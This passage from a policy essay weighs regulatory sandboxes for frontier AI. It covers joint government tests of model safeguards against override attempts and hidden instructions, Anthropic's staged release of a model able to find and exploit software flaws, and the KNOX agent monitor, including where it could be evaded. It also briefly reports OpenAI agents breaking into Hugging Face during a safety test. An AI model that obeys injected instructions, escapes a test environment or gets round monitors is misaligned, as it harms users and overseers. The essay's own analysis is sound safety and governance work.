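A frontier developer would avoid some of these problems, since it has finished products and can easily find partners abroad. But it would still have to satisfy regulators with different criteria. The process would also be too slow for it, since the first live tests began about nine months after applications opened.

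A smaller group of regulators with similar laws might do better, as the Canadian provinces did. The UK government's *Sandbox Report* argues that cross-border sandboxes for data can work if organisers define the problem carefully and choose the right regulators as partners. Two or three regulators might be enough for a bank's AI assistant, but a group that small would leave out nearly all the regulators of a model with users in 100 countries.

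### Why regulators might keep what they learn

Allen argues that rivalry between countries is a bigger obstacle than paperwork. Companies sell financial technology across borders, while countries and states compete to attract those companies. If one offers a lenient sandbox, others can respond with even weaker rules, and consumers everywhere lose protection.

Allen's second argument is that regulators may not share what they learn from sandboxes. Allen thinks the best reason to relax consumer protection in a sandbox is that regulators learn about new technology. But a regulator that wants its own country's companies to succeed has a reason to keep those lessons secret, because foreign regulators might pass them on to competitors. A regulator that would like to share may also hold back if it expects nothing in return. Joining a network doesn't remove either incentive.

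Allen also criticises GFIN for admitting only regulators committed to supporting innovation. This leaves out sceptical regulators, who might be the first to ask whether a product should be on the market.

The evidence for a race to weaker rules is mixed, as Allen acknowledges. By mid-2019 only six firms had used Arizona's sandbox. A company gains little from lenient rules that cover only one state's customers, and its founders may prefer to live where they can hire skilled staff. Lenient rules would be much more attractive if other authorities had to recognise the results of sandbox trials.

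GFIN's trials don't test the argument about secrecy well, because most failed before regulators had learned much that was worth hiding. In Bedrock AI's case, cooperation even spread, and Australia's securities regulator later worked with the company on a related tool. But that tool was meant to help regulators in their work, so they had good reason to share it.

Allen's argument about secrecy seems stronger for frontier models. A report on how to get past a model's safeguards could help criminals or a hostile state, as well as a competitor. Even close allies can't count on access. The White House decided to block British testers, though it later reversed the decision.

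### Tests that several governments ran together

Government evaluators have cooperated on test methods. Institutes and agencies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain, along with the European Commission, have run joint exercises through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* dates the first two to November 2024 and February 2025, and the network published the third in July 2025. The exercises were mainly meant to improve the tests, so the scores matter less than what the evaluators learned about testing.

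| | Second exercise | Third exercise, data leaks and fraud | Third exercise, hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models working as agents | Two unnamed open models |
| Languages compared | Ten | Nine | None |
| Main result | Safeguards slightly weaker outside English | Average pass rates of about 46% and 23% | The choice of benchmark affected scores most |

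In the second exercise, evaluators gave the models prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, and intellectual property, and tried to override the models' instructions. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the institutes produced more than 6,000 new translations of these prompts, in languages ranging from French and Mandarin to Kiswahili and Telugu.

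The models' safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, but scored within about 10 to 15% of the English results. They were weakest against attempts to override the models' instructions. In some languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, a model would warn the user but still give part of the harmful instructions. An authority that tested only in English would have missed these weaknesses.

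In the third exercise, evaluators tested agents' actions rather than their answers, asking them to use simulated tools for tasks such as moving money or posting messages. Depending on the task, an agent passed by refusing a criminal request, ignoring a malicious instruction hidden in a file, or safely handling a harmless but risky task. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the better agent passed 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other passed 14% to 35%. Agents scored slightly higher in English overall, but there was no consistent pattern.

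These rates overstate how dangerous the agents were, because they count as failures some harmless tasks that an agent could not complete. In English, this happened in about 30% of the harmless tasks. The evaluators also used only 156 tasks in each language and ran each task once.

Translation caused part of the difficulty. An agent's tools are computer code, and a tool could fail if someone translated a name in the task but not in the tool. An evaluator who saw only the scores might have attributed the failure to the agent's grasp of Telugu rather than to a mistake in the test.

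People also disagreed about what counted as safe, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. One official could therefore pass an agent that another would fail. Using AI models as judges didn't solve this, because the two models disagreed with human evaluators in about 23% and 28% of cases on average. They were usually more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin.

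In the hacking tests, teams from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office varied the test settings to see which ones affected the results. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process hardly helped, but one of the two models did worse when they made its output more random. UK AISI also reports that faults in the simulated computers came up in 13% to 40% of the tasks the agents failed. An authority that received only the final score could therefore conclude that a model was bad at hacking when the test was faulty.

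The joint exercises fall well short of a joint judgement on a new frontier model. The second used models that anyone could download, and the third kept its models' names secret, so no regulator could have acted on the results. Sharing a serious weakness in a named, unreleased model would require much more trust. The exercises were still useful because they let the institutes divide the work and repeat some tests without changing any country's laws. In the second exercise, Japan repeated the Japanese tests and Australia repeated the Mandarin ones, each with a slightly different computing set-up.

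### Why evidence is easier to share than relief

Regulatory relief granted in one country extends easily to another only where the same law applies in both, as the AI Act does within the EU. Elsewhere, each new country's authority has to agree, and any of them can keep the trial out of its own market. When countries share testing, each new authority can test in another language or check someone else's result. If two authorities disagree, they learn that the test or the model needs to be re-examined.

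Officials still need more tests and information before they can use evidence from a trial in another country. French officials couldn't judge how the shopping agent handles French websites from its low rate of wrong purchases in English. They would also need details of how the trial worked, which the developer might refuse to share for fear that they would leak or lead to a fine.

If it did agree, the FCA could warn officials in France and Arizona about the fake discount page before the release. Those officials could check that the fix worked and spend the rest of their time on local websites and law. They could also repeat any British test they doubted, so using a lenient regulator's evidence is less risky than accepting its waivers.

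## Designs for a sandbox built for frontier models

A sandbox for frontier models would have to produce evidence about the models themselves, which product trials do poorly. No government is known to have run such a sandbox. Some recent proposals combine sandboxes with frontier or generative AI, but they reserve the sandbox for participants other than frontier developers. Restricted releases, staged approval and hardware that records what an agent does come closer to what a frontier developer would need.

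### Sandboxes for everyone except the frontier developer

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) is named after the branch of financial supervision that looks for risks building up across many banks at once. It proposes an early-warning and response system to detect similar risks across frontier developers, as well as misuse and loss of control. Sandboxes are a small part of the plan, intended, along with rules that vary by tier, to avoid overburdening small and open-source developers. A sandbox could help a small company that sells access to its model, but it suits open-source developers less well because nobody can end a trial of a model whose weights are public.

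Bhargavi Ganesh, Jose Guridi and Thiago Moraes want to redesign sandboxes for generative AI to suit innovators outside ordinary companies. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Ganesh, Guridi & Moraes on AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026), they compared 16 sandboxes because generative AI lets many more people build systems without making them any better at complying with the law. A charity that built an advice service on a licensed model might well benefit from such a sandbox. But like the startup in Lyon, it couldn't inspect or change the model it depends on.

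The closest thing in law to a sandbox for frontier models is the one that the EU's AI Office may open, but it admits AI systems and not models. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) notes that the AI Act does not require any provider to enter a sandbox.

### A restricted release without a regulator

Anthropic's trial of a frontier model in spring 2026 resembled a sandbox in many ways, except that the company supervised it. The model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic didn't plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), instead offered it to organisations that could use it to repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

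The eleven launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model for defensive work, such as searching their own code for flaws or staging attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

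In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May with the same main title, the company reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. It gave the most detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects:

| Serious flaws in open-source software, by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
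| Of those, flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Of the checked flaws, real ones | 1,587 |
| Of the checked flaws, ones that were real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers, some without a check | 530 |
| Of the reported flaws, ones that maintainers had patched | 75 |

The main lesson was that finding flaws had become much easier than fixing them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. The timing of a wider release matters because an attacker with the same model could find a flaw before maintainers patched it.

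The results were also hard for outsiders to check. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release. The lack of patches was partly because many maintainers had only just received the reports. VulnCheck, a security company, asked whether the flaws were as severe as Claude had rated them. Anthropic's figures give some reason for doubt, because 38% of the flaws that people checked were false or less serious than the model had estimated.

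Anthropic had a good reason to keep the details from the public, since describing an unpatched flaw helps attackers find it. That reason doesn't apply to a regulator, which could have examined a random sample in confidence and published the error rate.

### From 50 organisations to the public

In the May update, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. On 2 June it extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the organisations.

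A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had gone from trusting only a handful of organisations with a model at this level to releasing one publicly in less than three months. The release came 18 days after Anthropic wrote that adequate safeguards didn't exist. That may have been enough time if Anthropic was already close to finishing them.

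Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic launched both on the same day, with Mythos 5 for Glasswing members. Fable 5 passes sensitive cybersecurity questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Glasswing provided little evidence about those safeguards because its members had the model to use its hacking ability and had no reason to hide what they were doing. Anthropic had planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. This is a sensible way to divide the risk, with trusted users testing the dangerous model while the public tests the safeguards on a weaker one. But no published standard specified how well the safeguards had to work before Anthropic could combine them with the more dangerous model, and the US government forced Fable off the market within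 days.

A sandbox plan could have set that standard in April. For example, it might have required that testers fail to find a universal jailbreak within a set number of hours, and that maintainers had patched a set share of the most serious flaws. The second condition would have been hard to meet, because maintainers had patched 75 of 530 such flaws by late May.

A regulator could also have chosen the participants by public criteria. Three of the launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, sell access to the model through their cloud services, so they had a commercial interest in its success. A regulator might have included some participants that did no business with Anthropic, and given the US agency that defends critical infrastructure earlier access.

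None of this would have worked if the regulator couldn't understand the results or took months to approve each participant. The private arrangement's speed was an advantage because other companies were expected to develop similar models soon. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body combining public and private organisations might eventually be the best place for this kind of security work.

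In October the company began moving Glasswing members into a programme with three permanent levels of access. Qualified security professionals apply for the level that suits their work. The programme has no exit report or end date, so it looks more like a licence issued by the developer than a trial.

Staged access works unusually well against hacking, because the people who get the model first can use it to protect everyone else. Giving trusted laboratories a two-month head start would protect the public much less from biological weapons, because a software patch can take two weeks but a vaccine usually takes far longer.

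### Permission before training and before release

In approval regulation, a company can't sell a product until a regulator has seen evidence that it's safe and given permission. The idea isn't new for AI. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, had already considered licences for frontier models. *Certified Safe* (2024) works out a detailed procedure based on the way the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft:

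1. A developer that plans to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power applies for permission to begin. It gives the regulator a timetable and estimates of how the model's abilities will grow, and the regulator verifies its safety and security measures.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator writes a list of requirements for release. The developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
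3. After training, the experiments take place and the regulator compares the results with the list.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a card stating how the developer may deploy it and which safety measures must continue.

A sandbox might require that the model give beginners no significant help in making a dangerous virus. The developer could propose an experiment in which beginners attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, half of them with the model's help and half without. Before anyone knew the result, both sides would agree on how large a difference between the two groups was acceptable. There was no such prior agreement in the dispute over Fable 5.

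This is the reverse of a sandbox, because *Certified Safe* would create a requirement where most countries have none, whereas the FCA relaxed one that was hindering the house-moving firm. Regulators could still combine the two, because the deployment card could allow a small early release and state how many customers the model may serve and for what purposes.

The case for copying aviation rests on its safety record. *Certified Safe* counts only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. But that figure excludes the 346 people who died abroad in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The FAA had certified that aircraft after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's employees. A regulator with too few AI evaluators would be tempted to rely on developers in the same way.

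An aircraft also has one main purpose, and engineers have spent a century learning how aircraft fail. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements for a safe frontier model, or reliable experiments to test each one. Without both, a certificate would mean only that the model had passed the tests that existed at the time. The paper also acknowledges that a computing threshold might catch the wrong models and that a developer might use an unapproved model internally.

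Its history of American drug regulation shows the danger of short deadlines. A 1938 law, passed after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people, made companies submit evidence of safety but gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to refuse a drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after another drug had caused birth defects. The SANDBOX Act's deadlines would similarly give agencies too little time for review.

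### Lighter forms of approval

Developers could start with much less than full certification. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that they first notify the government of large training runs. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval, as companies already do for rocket launches and some biological experiments. The paper argues that sharing an assessment would add little work, because developers already plan such expensive projects carefully. That is convincing for notification and risk assessments, but waiting for approval is a much bigger burden, since the developer's computers could sit idle while officials decide.

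annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a fixed waiting period instead, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. The developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. Until the period ended, its staff could use that version only for safety testing, although they could continue training it. An auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, such as when the developer needed a new version to stop a harmful one.

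The fingerprint proves which version of a model the developer tested, which solves a small but persistent problem with model trials. The rule also covers models that the public never sees. But a waiting period only guarantees time for tests and doesn't ensure a good result. It also wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because that happened during a safety test, and the rule allows safety tests from the first day.

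### How KNOX supervises an agent

KNOX, a prototype that researchers in Canada published in October 2026, is a test environment that supervises agents automatically and keeps records a regulator can check. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) call it the first regulatory sandbox, but it doesn't include any agreement with a regulator or relief from rules.

Imagine that a user asks an agent to collect reviews of a kettle and email a summary to a colleague. One of the reviews contains a hidden instruction to send the user's contacts to a stranger. KNOX handles the task as follows:

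1. **Protected hardware.** The agent runs in a part of the computer's chips that keeps its data encrypted, so even the server's operating system can't read the model's weights. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, which lets outsiders confirm what is running.
2. **A list of permitted actions.** Before the agent reads any reviews, a separate planning model turns the request into an ordered list: get the reviews, then email the colleague. The list also states which privacy laws apply, what the agent's tools may do on the computer, and when the task must stop.
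3. **A monitor.** Whenever the agent tries to use a tool, the monitor checks that the tool, the details and the order match the list. Emailing the contacts to a stranger isn't on the list, so the monitor blocks it. A second language model judges whether sharing personal data would break the law, and filters in the operating system stop a tool from doing something forbidden on its own.
4. **A signed record.** KNOX records every action and every decision to allow or block it. Regulators can check the record on their own computers, without seeing the weights.

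To make the record hard to alter, KNOX links its entries in a chain:

c_i = H(c_{i−1} ‖ i ‖ m_i)

H is a function that turns any data into a short fingerprint, m_i is the fingerprint of entry i, and ‖ means joining the pieces. Each value c_i therefore depends on every entry before it. If the developer deleted the blocked email from the record, all the later values would change, and the last one would no longer match the value the chip had signed.

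French and Spanish officials could both check the same record without relying on each other or the developer. This would make evidence from a trial much easier to share across borders. It could also reassure a developer worried about leaks, although the record would still reveal what its agent had done.

### What the KNOX tests found

Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX with three small models from Meta, Google and Mistral, using 400 test cases and simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Amazon.

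| Check | Forbidden actions blocked | Permitted actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use against the list | 100% | 100% |
| Actions on the computer itself | 100% | 100% |
| Stop conditions | 100% | 100% |
| Privacy law, Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 96% |
| Privacy law, Gemma 3 12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Privacy law, Ministral 3 14B | 100% | 90% |

The perfect scores follow mostly from the design, because the monitor blocks anything that differs from the list. But in a separate set of 100 cases, the monitor alone prevented only 74% of forbidden actions on the computer. Adding the operating system's filters raised this to 100%.

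Privacy law was harder because it requires judgement. When Gemma was the agent, KNOX let through almost one in five unlawful disclosures. A regulator could use such a check to find suspicious cases, but a person would still have to review a sample of the cases it allowed.

The checks added less than 1% to the running time in every test. This excludes the slowdown from the protected hardware itself, which was below 7% in earlier benchmarks. Slower running time is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle.

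KNOX could make agents less useful. If a shop's website fails, a good agent will try another shop, but KNOX would block that unless the planner had expected the failure. Duddu and colleagues accept some loss of usefulness in a sandbox, where a regulator could use the share of blocked actions to help decide whether to allow release. But that share would include both dangerous actions and sensible improvisation, so a regulator would have to look at what the agent was trying to do.

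### Where KNOX would struggle with a frontier model

The tests used only models whose weights anyone can download. The hardware should also protect secret weights, but the researchers haven't shown this with a frontier developer's model, which would run on many more chips.

They also exclude attacks by someone with physical access to the machine. This is a serious gap if the developer owns the data centre, because it would have physical access to the hardware that is supposed to prevent it from cheating. Regulators could require the trial to run in someone else's data centre, though the developer might worry more about theft there. The chip's signature also doesn't directly prove that the operating system's filters were on.

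Those filters are part of Linux, the operating system on most servers. In April Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had combined several flaws in the core of Linux to take complete control of a machine. Maintainers have fixed those flaws, but a model with this ability might find others. KNOX's tests used much weaker models and covered instructions hidden in outside data, not a capable agent trying to break out.

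Duddu and colleagues suggest that KNOX could have contained an escape like the one at OpenAI by blocking network access and recording each attempt. It might have, but for a hacking test the regulator would have to drop the list of expected steps, because such tests measure whether a model can find steps that nobody planned. Only the limits on the network and the computer would still make sense.

The larger limitation is that KNOX checks whether an agent's actions follow a policy but doesn't measure what the model could do. The tests assume an honest user. If a malicious user asked for a computer virus, the planner might list the steps to write one, and the agent would follow the list perfectly unless another rule stopped it. A chatbot that explained how to make a biological weapon might not use any tools. KNOX can be adapted for chatbots by having a second model judge the answers, but that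 model would need the same expertise as a human evaluator.

### The designs and the five assumptions

Each design meets some of the five assumptions behind ordinary sandboxes better than an ordinary sandbox trial of a frontier model would.

| Assumption | Staged access | Approval in stages | KNOX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known use | Yes, if access is for one purpose, such as defensive security | Only if the deployment card limits uses | Yes, one task at a time |
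| Limited market | Yes, while the developer keeps the weights | Yes, where the law applies | It limits the agent's actions, not its customers |
| Harm that someone can pay for | No | No | No |
| Regulator who understands the product | Glasswing had no regulator | Needs far more expertise than most authorities have | Makes records easier to check, but not dangers easier to judge |
| Rule to relax | None | Creates one | None |

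None of the designs makes a catastrophe affordable. They can only make one less likely, so the question of who pays remains.

The regulator's lack of expertise is easier to work around. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend starting with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, and supervising closely how developers follow them. They assume that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but can judge whether a company's methods are adequate. The principles would gradually become more specific as regulators built up expertise.

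A regulator could have supervised Glasswing this way. It could have asked Anthropic for evidence that its classifier worked without having to tell the company how to build it. The conditions for moving to the next stage or stopping would still need to be specific from the start to avoid another dispute like the one over Fable 5.

A sandbox for frontier models might be more useful for writing rules than for relaxing them. The AI Act already provides for this, since sandbox reports must include lessons and, where relevant, recommendations for changing the Act, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. If the AI Office supervised a staged release, it could record which tests predicted problems and which safeguards failed, then propose requiring every developer to use the tests and safeguards that worked.
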